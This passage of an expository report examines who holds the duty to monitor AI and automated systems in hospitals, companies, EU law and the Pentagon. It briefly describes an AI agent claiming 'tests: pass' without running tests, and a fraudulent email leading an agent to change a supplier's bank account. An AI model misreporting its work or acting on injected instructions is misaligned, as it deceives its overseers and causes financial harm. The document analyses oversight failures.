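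In the 2024 survey, hospitals also reported who was accountable for evaluating models, and could choose more than one answer. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive models, 60% named division or department leaders, 56% a clinical decision support committee or similar, 55% a senior executive, and 41% IT staff. Only 3% chose none. About three-quarters chose at least two, and 13% chose all five.

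Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where good practice is to have three "lines of defense": the staff who run a model, the risk managers who oversee them, and the internal auditors who check both. The hospital survey can't show whether the committee and the department heads had divided the work like this or each assumed that the other was doing it. If they had not divided it, most hospitals would resemble the Berlin pairs who shared a check and expected only a joint score. It is also odd that IT staff came last, since they are well placed to see every prediction a model makes.

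Generative AI will add to the monitoring work. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to draft clinical notes from recordings of visits. Hospitals that used AI had an average of about nine uses for it. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records supplier, compared with 68% of those using predictive AI, so more of the monitoring will involve more than one organisation.

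A drafted note also cannot be checked against a later outcome, such as a diagnosis. The clinician who corrects the draft may be the only person who sees the mistake. A hospital could count corrections, but a falling count might mean either that the tool has improved or that tired clinicians have stopped reading closely.

### How little is known about live monitoring

Researchers have published little about whether monitoring catches problems in models that are guiding care. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development, and their first review includes only 18. Some of these covered silent trials, statistical methods or staff readiness rather than live monitoring. The direct evidence came mostly from rich countries and was weighted towards radiology.

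Their review of 25 earlier reviews found that the literature consistently recommends monitoring but has weak standards for how to do it, which results should trigger action, and what that action should be. Evidence from systems in routine use was sparse here too. The included reviews may have relied on some of the same studies, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

Neither review shows that hospitals aren't monitoring. Both covered published literature, and a hospital that finds and fixes a fault has little reason to write a paper about it. Still, more than half of the hospitals that use predictive models report monitoring them, although few researchers have measured the benefits. One theme of the first review is that monitoring was more useful when connected to a way of correcting the problem. This is plausible, but El Arab and colleagues drew it from very different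 kinds of study and do not present it as a tested standard.

### Current guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that works with hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. The guidance places the main duty on the organisation that uses the tool, on the grounds that tools often come from outside, may get no consistent external review, and can change as data drift or providers update them. Under the guidance, the organisation should have a policy that identifies who is responsible for monitoring each tool locally, appoint at least one person with technical expertise to lead its use of AI, and keep its board informed.

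The guidance is less firm on how the provider and hospital should divide the work. It notes that "monitoring responsibility should be discussed as part of third-party procurement and contracting". The hospital may monitor the system itself, pay another firm to do it, or rely on a dashboard from the provider. Whoever does it needs a channel to the provider, so that the hospital hears about updates that call for an extra check and the provider hears about local faults. A hospital could discuss responsibility without settling who compares predictions with outcomes, which is the same gap as in the lender's contract.

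Riskier tools should be checked more often, so tools that inform or drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. The guidance lists six local monitoring tasks, including testing performance, checking that data are up to date, and reporting problems to leaders and providers, but it doesn't list deciding who may switch a tool off.

The guidance is voluntary. In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a certificate based on it (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI had just released more detailed playbooks, which include a section on managing outside suppliers. The certificate covers a hospital's governance and monitoring processes but does not certify any AI product (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Its value will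 depend on whether assessors check that hospitals use these processes, because auditors at Buncefield had confirmed that management systems existed without checking whether anyone used them.

Federal regulators divide the field among themselves. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe the roles:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale.
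- The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies records software and requires disclosures about the predictive tools in it.
- The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services influence hospitals through payment and the conditions for taking part in federal programmes.

The FDA has moved some way towards overseeing devices after sale. It now accepts plans in which a developer sets out in advance how it will change a device and check the result, and it puts more weight on continuous assessment of performance. These duties fall mainly on the developer, who may not have the hospital's outcome data. Many hospital models also never go through FDA review. Conteh and colleagues conclude that surveillance after sale and clarity about accountability are two of the main gaps in US regulation. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives legal duties to both providers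 and deployers.

### An owner, a threshold and a power to stop

Few examples have been published, so a hospital has to work out much of the arrangement itself. The hospital with 100 septic patients a month could make its senior sepsis doctor the owner of the model, with a named deputy. Each month the informatics team would give her a list of patients whose records suggest sepsis, whether or not the model raised an alert. She or a colleague would confirm the cases and count how many the model had caught.

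She also needs to know in advance what count should prompt an investigation. If she investigates whenever the monthly count is 71 or lower, and the model still catches 80% of cases, chance will cause a false alarm about once every 50 months. If the model has slipped to 60%, the count will be that low in about 99% of months.

Switching off a sepsis model is a harder decision than disconnecting Knight's router, which would only have stopped trading. A model that has slipped to 60% may still be finding some patients before the doctors do, and nurses may have come to rely on it. The owner should be able to suspend the alerts the same day, without waiting for a committee, but she also needs a substitute ready, such as an extra round of manual checks. She should also count how many patients the model found before the doctors did, since a model that finds almost none first is only giving staff more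 alerts to deal with.

Measuring accuracy is not enough, because a correct alert does not help the patient if it goes to a doctor who has gone home. *A Relational Framework* recommends tracking whether results reach the right professional, how often clinicians override them, and whether alerts lead to completed follow-up.

### Whether small hospitals can afford it

Chang and colleagues report that among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 65% of those with 400 or more beds monitored all or most of their models, compared with 53% of those with fewer than 100. These survey results partly support the usual objection that only large hospitals have the staff and money for monitoring. But the gap between members of a larger system (62%) and independent hospitals (38%) was twice as wide. Belonging to a system may therefore matter more than size, perhaps because a central team can monitor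 models for many hospitals, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

For a single model, the labour may not be the main obstacle. A hospital with five septic patients a month has few charts to read. Its trouble is that five cases reveal almost nothing. With a rule that gives about a 2% chance of a false scare each time, the same fall from 80% to 60% would come to light as follows:

| Septic patients counted | Time at 100 a month | Time at 5 a month | Investigate if the model caught | Chance of noticing the fall |
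|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | About a week | 5 months | 15 or fewer | 58% |
| 60 | Under 3 weeks | 12 months | 41 or fewer | 93% |
| 100 | 1 month | 20 months | 71 or fewer | 99% |

Even with more money and a named, competent monitor, the small hospital could take a year to be reasonably sure that the model had got worse, because it treats so few septic patients.

The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals monitor riskier tools more closely, use the quality and safety committees they already have, and draw on providers or outside firms. Huang and colleagues propose federal incentives like those that spread electronic records after 2009, and more financial and technical help from health systems and records suppliers. Most of their proposals would help small hospitals adopt the technology. If the money doesn't also pay for monitoring, more hospitals could end up with models that nobody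 checks.

Pooling data across hospitals addresses the shortage of cases. Twenty hospitals that each see five septic patients a month would have 100 in total, and a provider or shared service could notice a general decline as quickly as a large hospital could. The contract would have to specify who compiles the figures and who receives them. But a pooled figure can hide a fault at one site. If the model fails completely at one of the twenty hospitals, the overall catch rate falls only from 80% to 76%.

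Each hospital therefore still needs somebody to watch the data going into the model. This can be done without waiting for patients to fall ill. If a laboratory renames a test, every result for that test may go blank on the same day, and an automatic count of blanks would show the problem by the next morning, even in a hospital with 20 beds.

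## AI agents at work in companies

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading an email, looking up an order and sending a reply, without waiting for a person to request each step. Definitions vary, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* notes, but most involve this ability to act without constant supervision. By contrast, a hospital's sepsis model makes predictions, and doctors and nurses decide what to do about them.

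*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger that works in a company's finance department. It reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, writes a memo about any discrepancy and recommends whether to pay. It can request missing documents or schedule a routine invoice for payment, but a manager has to approve each payment before it goes out.

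The lender's credit model produced one score per applicant, so an analyst could compare scores with repayments. An agent may take 20 steps to handle one invoice, and each step relies on the earlier ones. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right for only about 82% of invoices. A manager who reads only the final recommendation may not know which step went wrong.

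Agents also remove some of the points where people used to look at the work. When a clerk passes a file to a colleague, the colleague usually glances at it before adding anything. The company may never have recorded this as a check, so nobody notices that it's gone when an agent does both jobs.

An agent may also work in several systems at once. If Heath Ledger could update suppliers' details, a fraudulent email might lead it to change a supplier's bank account. The purchasing team would see an invoice that matched an order, the supplier records team would see a routine update, and the finance team would see a payment on schedule. Each step "may look reasonable in isolation", as ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* puts it. Only someone who compared the three sets of records would see that the bank account had changed just before the payment. At Buncefield, responsibility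 for the neglected equipment was unclear between a depot and its contractor. An agent can create the same kind of gap between departments of one company.

### Mistakes that ran for hours

Two recent cases show how far an agent's mistake can spread before anyone stops it. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring software company Teramind, described them to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells them. At a large American retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions made it send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At a consumer electronics company, a marketing employee used AI to set and publish prices. The AI offered a leading product at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

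Walter's company sells monitoring software, and he did not publicly identify either firm, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. It is also uncertain whether responsibility was unclear in either case, because the accounts don't show who was supposed to watch the emails or the prices. The employee who set up each system may have known that monitoring it was their job.

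In both cases, a limit would probably have helped more than having someone monitor the decisions. The retailer could have sent the first 50 emails and held the rest until somebody had read a few. The electronics company could have required a second person's approval for any discount above, say, 30%. As at Knight Capital, somebody would still have to choose and test these limits.

### An experiment with "AI employees"

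Some companies give their AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. The researchers then tested whether describing an AI system as an employee changes how well managers check its work.

Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three groups, which differed only in who they were told had drafted the documents: an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex who also reported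 to the manager.

The main measure of how well managers checked documents was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. If a document has 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the first share is 35% and the second is 70%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.47, which is close to the average score in the experiment.

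Across all the managers, the three descriptions made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome, but there were effects among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart. The table's last column is the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" description.

| Outcome | All managers: change from "AI tool" to "AI employee" | Managers with agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Managers with agents on the chart: "AI employee" |
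|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | −0.4 points | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them money | +2.6 points | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | −1.7 points | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI system | +3.2 points | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score fell from 0.44 to 0.37, a relative drop of about 16%. With 20 errors to find, that means missing one or two more.

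All of these managers were clearly responsible for reviewing the documents, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody holds that duty. It suggests that people may perform a duty less well when the description of the work makes it feel like someone else's. Ordinary social loafing would probably also have reduced checking of documents written by human employees, but Wiles and colleagues found no such drop.

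The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their organisation's chart, it included about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description. The accuracy result is based on even fewer, because only 713 managers submitted reviewed documents. The difference between this subgroup and the other managers is significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy and second reviews, but only at the weaker 10% level for accountability.

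It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this subgroup analysis before they saw the results. They call it their primary way of dividing the sample, and they asked about organisation charts before the experiment began. But the public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes without mentioning organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. A subgroup result that follows an overall null result deserves some suspicion until someone replicates it.

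The experiment also does not show that putting an agent on the chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but the companies had chosen their own charts. Companies with agents on the chart were larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and use of AI did not explain the pattern, but these managers might differ in some way that nobody measured, such as having worked with agents that rarely made mistakes.

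### How the result became general

Some accounts of the experiment did not mention that the result came from managers with agents on the chart. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), reported that participants who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applied the 16% figure to managers in general. The large majority of managers had no agents on the chart, and for them the estimated effect on accuracy was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

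Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* correctly limits the result to the subgroup but describes it as a 16% fall in "monitoring intensity", when the 16% is a fall in accuracy. Accuracy can fall without any visible fall in effort, as it did among the Berlin students who checked circuit boards after a robot had.

HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that describing an agent as an employee barely mattered to most managers. It quotes Wiles as saying that managers who asked for a second review were "kicking it down the road". Matthew Kropp, another of the researchers, told Fortune that these managers were passing responsibility to someone else.

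The second reviews can be read another way. The experiment paid managers for requesting one if they had found less than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had found most. Managers in the subgroup found well under half on average, so requesting a review was usually the right choice. Those who thought they were checking an AI employee made the choice that suited their own performance more often than those checking an AI tool.

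The extra reviews might make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose each second reviewer independently finds 37% of the remaining errors. In the "AI tool" group, half of the managers get a second review, and the final share of errors found is about 49%. In the "AI employee" group, the managers find only 30% of the errors themselves, but 72% of them get a second review, so the final share is also about 49%. Reaching that share takes 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. But if the second reviewers also think of the author as an AI employee and find only 30% of the remaining errors, the final share drops to 45%. Wiles and colleagues did not test what second reviewers would find, so this is only a hypothetical calculation.

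### Where people put the blame

The experiment is also evidence about how people assign blame when they work with AI. After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else.

When a human employee had supposedly written the documents, managers assigned their team about 12 points more responsibility than with an AI tool, and the AI system about 14 points less. Their own share hardly changed. When managers with agents on the chart thought an AI employee had written the documents, their own share fell by about 9 points and the AI system's rose by about 8. They seem to have shifted part of their own responsibility to the AI employee, but not to the human one.

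Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for situations in which managers feel that some of the responsibility lies with the AI, but the company can't discipline software or stop its pay. One manager they interviewed said of mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

This result is the opposite of the one in the study of partly automated cars, where participants blamed the driver. The reason may be that those participants were judging strangers, while the managers were judging themselves. If so, the operator of an automated system could feel less responsible than before and still get most of the blame from others. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

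### The Wharton survey

Outside the laboratory, managers disagree about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. Wharton Human-AI Research, at the University of Pennsylvania, and the consultancy GBK Collective published a survey in October 2026 called *The Adaptive Advantage*, according to Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem*. They asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. According to Entrepreneur, the answers were roughly:

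| Who should answer for the mistake | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | A quarter |
| That employee's manager | A quarter |
| The company's risk team | A quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Not sure | 10% |

The split in these answers could reflect differences between companies rather than widespread confusion, since the respondents presumably came from many companies. If a quarter of companies assigned such mistakes to the employee, a quarter to the manager and a quarter to the risk team, the survey would produce much the same split even if everyone knew the rule at their own company. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were unsure. A better test would be to ask several people at one company who is responsible and see whether they name the same person.

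When Jeremy Korst, a partner at GBK Collective who co-wrote the report, asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often say they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese account of Bloomberg's coverage. This is one consultant's impression, but it is more telling than respondents' views of what is fair because it concerns what companies have decided.

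Both the survey and Korst's remark are about who is to blame after a mistake, which Sommerville called consequential responsibility. A company could decide who is to blame and still have nobody monitoring the agent.

A few surveys measure something closer to responsibility for monitoring. In 2025, the software company Asana surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in Britain and the United States, and a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. A worker who notices an agent sending strange emails can do little without knowing whom to tell. Gerut (2026) reported in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* that only 34% of senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Pearl Meyer said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. That survey had 116 respondents in all, and the person who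 decides to buy an agent doesn't necessarily monitor it.

In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 70% of respondents were using or testing AI agents, 49% had continuous monitoring and only 18% had a formal list of all their agents. If these percentages cover the same organisations, at least 31% said they were continuously monitoring their agents without a complete list of what to monitor. WitnessAI sells AI security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but a company that doesn't know which agents it has can't have made someone responsible for monitoring each one.

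In the Wharton survey, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of managers let AI do the work but require a person's approval before anything takes effect, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. Approval is therefore the most common safeguard, but it becomes less reliable when approvers can't keep up with the work they review.

### The responsibility vacuum

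In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that approval loses its meaning once an agent produces decisions faster than people can check them. They focus mainly on software development, where agents write code, automated tests check it, and a human reviewer approves it before it goes into use.

In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it might go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* when *D* has taken place and no person or other entity *E* had both:

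Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

The phrase is older, as Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge, and researchers had used it for hospitals where responsibility for monitoring AI was fragmented. In the newer sense, a named reviewer signs every decision. Of the five kinds of unclear duty, this is the one where an organisation assigns the duty on paper to someone who cannot do it.

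Romanchuk and Bondar argue that reviewers can understand what they sign as long as the number of decisions needing approval each hour is no greater than the number people can properly check, and that when it is far greater, reviewers have to rely on substitutes such as a green tick from the automated tests. They call this "ritual review".

If something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the tests, but the evidence that they were run may be the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a program that treats the words "tests: pass" in the report as proof that the agent ran the tests, when it may only have written the words. Everyone has then followed the procedure without anyone examining the code.

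Romanchuk and Bondar present no data, and their conclusion assumes that agents can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, that a person must formally approve each decision, that the organisation values speed over careful checking, and that it assigns responsibility for single decisions but puts nobody in charge of the whole batch. Many companies probably meet these conditions, but a company can change most of them.

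### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose a company's agents take 600 actions an hour that need approval (*G*), and five reviewers can each properly check 40 an hour, or 200 in total (*H*). The agents then take three times as many of these actions as the reviewers can properly check.

Suppose five reviewers divide 600 AI agent actions an hour equally, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Each reviewer has 120 actions an hour and 30 seconds for each one. They can give every action a third of the time it needs, or check 40 properly and approve the other 80 unread. If they do the latter and 1% of the actions are wrong, then in an average hour they will catch at most two of the six wrong actions and approve at least four. The records will show about 600 approvals an hour, but not which 400 were unread.

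Reviewers who rush approvals are more likely to catch crude errors and miss subtle ones than to miss everything. With 30 seconds, a reviewer could still notice a $500,000 payment to a stationery supplier, though probably not one changed digit in a bank account number. Romanchuk and Bondar's view that checking stops working altogether below some minimum time, instead of getting gradually worse, therefore seems too strong. But catching only the crude errors may be worse than catching nothing, because reviewers then regularly see evidence that the system works.

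The figure of 40 an hour is invented, and few companies are likely to know their own figure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A company could estimate this by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at different speeds.

### Whether better tools can help

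Romanchuk and Bondar's boldest claim is that better tools "cannot restore personalized responsibility". In the example, though, they can:

| Change | Actions needing approval per hour | Proper checks available per hour | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Ten more reviewers | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| A tool that cuts a proper check to 30 seconds | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Fixed limits that handle 450 routine actions | 150 | 200 | 0 |
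| The 30-second tool, with twice as many agents | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

Romanchuk and Bondar derive only the weaker claim that, however good the tools are, some rate of actions would overwhelm the reviewers. This is true, but it doesn't show that a company must run its agents at that rate. The last row of the table describes a choice by management, which a company can avoid by tying the number of agents to its measured checking capacity. They list slowing the agents down as one of three ways out, and add that it gives up the advantage of scale. A company with better tools gives up less of that advantage.

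The tool that companies usually add is another automated test. Reviewers who are short of time rely on its green tick and spend less time looking at the work itself. They may also lose the habit of looking, which fits older experiments on automation complacency. A tool that shows the invoice, the purchase order and a recent change of bank account side by side makes the evidence quicker to examine. Both kinds of tool reduce the time per approval, so a manager who measures only speed can't tell whether reviewers are examining the evidence faster or examining less of it.

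*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of a rational worker who chooses how much to delegate to AI and how much to verify. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. A slightly better checking tool could therefore lead someone who approves everything unread to start checking, and a slightly worse one could do the reverse. Nobody has shown that reviewers in real companies behave like this.

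A tool can also take decisions away from the reviewers, as in the row with fixed limits. Somebody must then be responsible for the limits, because nobody examines the 450 routine actions individually. This resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's second option, which is to make a person responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system. Their third option is to let the system act on its own and hold the organisation liable for the results. They admit that this only formalises the responsibility vacuum, and somebody would still have to monitor the system.

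The owner of a batch needs a different kind of check. Suppose that each hour, instead of approving all 600 actions, the five reviewers properly check a random 200 and let the other 400 go ahead. Normally 0.5% of actions are wrong, so they expect to find one error. The owner investigates if they find five or more, which happens by chance about once in 280 hours. If a software update raises the error rate to 5%, the owner has about a 97% chance of finding out within the first full hour, assuming the reviewers recognise every error they see. The reviewers do no more work than before, but the owner can now truthfully claim to know how well the agents are performing.

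That person also needs the authority to stop the agents. Wiles, in HCAMag, recommends that every agent have a human owner who is "held responsible" if it does something wrong. This establishes who is to blame, but an owner with no time to look at samples and no power to suspend the agent is in the same position as the lender's compliance officer.

Sampling also comes too late for some mistakes. In the hour after the faulty update, the agents would take about 30 wrong actions, and about 20 of them would go ahead. The company can apologise for emails with the wrong delivery date, but if one of the actions sends $2 million to a stranger's bank account, finding the pattern an hour later may not get the money back. The company would therefore still want a person to approve every payment above a certain size.

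## Rules and methods for assigning the duty to monitor

There is no standard answer to who should monitor a company's AI agents or other automated systems. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after launch and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among the questions that remained open. Someone at a workshop also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

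More than 200 people from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society attended. The list records the questions they asked. It doesn't measure how many organisations lack an answer, and a particular company may have settled a question that is still open for the field as a whole.

Assigning the duty to monitor is difficult partly because monitoring covers several jobs. Rao and colleagues sort them into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure stays up, how people interact with it, whether attackers can exploit it, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. The lender's data team can compare scores with repayments, but it probably can't judge whether a rejection letter is lawful. The lender may therefore need to make different people responsible for different kinds of fault in the credit model.

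### How the EU AI Act divides the work

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act divide the duty to monitor high-risk AI systems between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it |
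| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; monitor the system by following the provider's instructions; report risks and suspend use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, under a written plan |

Article 26 requires the person named to oversee a system to have authority and support, whose absence is easy to miss when responsibility exists only on paper. The lender could not satisfy it by appointing a compliance officer who has no access to the scores. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because some of the second checkers in Berlin did much less when they could see a reliable partner's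 result.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements without changing the wording of either article. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The date for Article 72 is less clear, because Digital Policy Alert lists providers' monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 for some systems in regulated products.

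The amendments also loosened the rules for the provider's monitoring plan. The original law required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now only has to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems. A document published by the Austrian Parliament describes the removal of a standard plan as added flexibility. That is reasonable, since a credit model and a surgical robot need different plans, but it also gives a provider more freedom to write a plan that doesn't specify where the outcome data will come from.

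### Data that the provider may never receive

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to analyse data that "may be provided by deployers" or collected through other sources. The provider has to monitor, but others often hold the evidence it needs. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier study of transparency, which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer learns this, through monitoring or from a customer, and tells them. Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Privacy law and promises to customers may also stop a deployer from sharing its logs.

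A deployer may also have nothing to report because it hasn't noticed the fault. For example, if the provider instructs a lender to watch only for error messages, the lender can follow those instructions exactly while its borrowers stop repaying.

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider, and that the provider writes the instructions. The provider could use those instructions to require a monthly comparison of scores with repayments, and ask for the totals, which need not identify any borrower. It can also learn from complaints and its own tests. This is a good answer where both companies want the arrangement to work, but Article 72 does not require them to agree in writing on who sends what to whom. The Act does require such an agreement between the provider and the companies that supply it with models or components. A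 similar agreement with deployers would fill the kind of gap that Total and Motherwell left at Buncefield.

The duties can also pass to a deployer, which becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then hand over documentation, give access for testing, and describe the system's known limitations and failure modes. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A lender that adapts a general-purpose scoring tool could therefore take on the provider's monitoring duty without knowing enough to perform it.

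Financial institutions get some special treatment. One that provides its own credit model may build the monitoring into systems it already has under financial law, and one that deploys somebody else's model can meet its monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it helps borrowers only if those rules lead somebody to examine the model's results. IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, reports that further guidelines on deployers' duties and on responsibilities along the supply chain are being prepared.

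### Overseeing one decision or all of them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why human oversight often fails, and counts oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves decisions and is not a formality. Like Ben Green, the EDPS thinks rules built on simple assumptions about human overseers can give false reassurance.

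One assumption about human oversight is that overseers can make changes. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Another assumption is that a system's recommendation doesn't affect the judgement of the person reviewing it. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

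The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. For example, if a loan officer departs from the credit model in only one case out of a hundred, the lender should judge its safeguards as though the officer were not there.

The paper focuses on real-time oversight, because a person can then intervene before a decision takes effect. This helps with a single unusual application, but not with drift, which appears only across many results.

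In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk for American banks. It called on banks to keep an inventory of their models, compare predictions with outcomes, and have people who had not built a model validate it. The guidance dealt mainly with a model's overall results. It also covered purchased models, so a bank could not leave the checking to the seller. This made the bank, which held the repayment records, responsible for the main check, whereas the EU gives the provider a duty that depends on the deployer's records.

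The 2011 guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Stephen Geskey apparently lacked that influence in Michigan when he advised against the agency's fraud rules.

### A mandate without staff or a charter

Duties assigned in writing can also lapse. In June 2022, the Department of Defense (2022) published a plan for the responsible use of AI that gave each task to a named office or official. The Pentagon's chief AI office was to fully staff its responsible-AI team. A working council with members from across the department was to adopt a charter, and each member organisation was to appoint a lead with adequate authority and resources.

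The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the results on 14 October 2026. According to Military Times, the responsible-AI team had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April. The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. It still had no charter defining its members' duties or how often they should meet.

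Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the team from organising meetings. Four parts of the department said that during the break they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. Nobody had set a schedule, so there was no missed date to complain about, and the gap could lengthen without anyone deciding to close the council. A charter with fixed meetings would have made the lapse visible within weeks, but it would not have fixed the shortage of seven staff.

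GAO also surveyed 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes this less alarming. The news reports on the audit don't link the empty posts or the idle council to any accident, and the council's role was to share advice, not to monitor weapons. The audit is good evidence that a duty can lapse, but it only weakly supports the claim that this lapse caused the officials' uncertainty.

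The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General had already found that the chief AI office's roles were "not clearly defined" to the rest of the department, partly because two policy documents were still drafts in June 2024. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that an earlier GAO recommendation was also still open. It called for the office to assign responsibility for finishing the work of identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce.

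But Pentagon leaders may have wanted speed more than oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. If leaders don't want the work done, clearer job descriptions won't change much. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to issue a charter and address staffing. KJZZ reported that it had not carried them out by 22 October, though that was only eight days after GAO's report.

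### Two ways to look for gaps in advance

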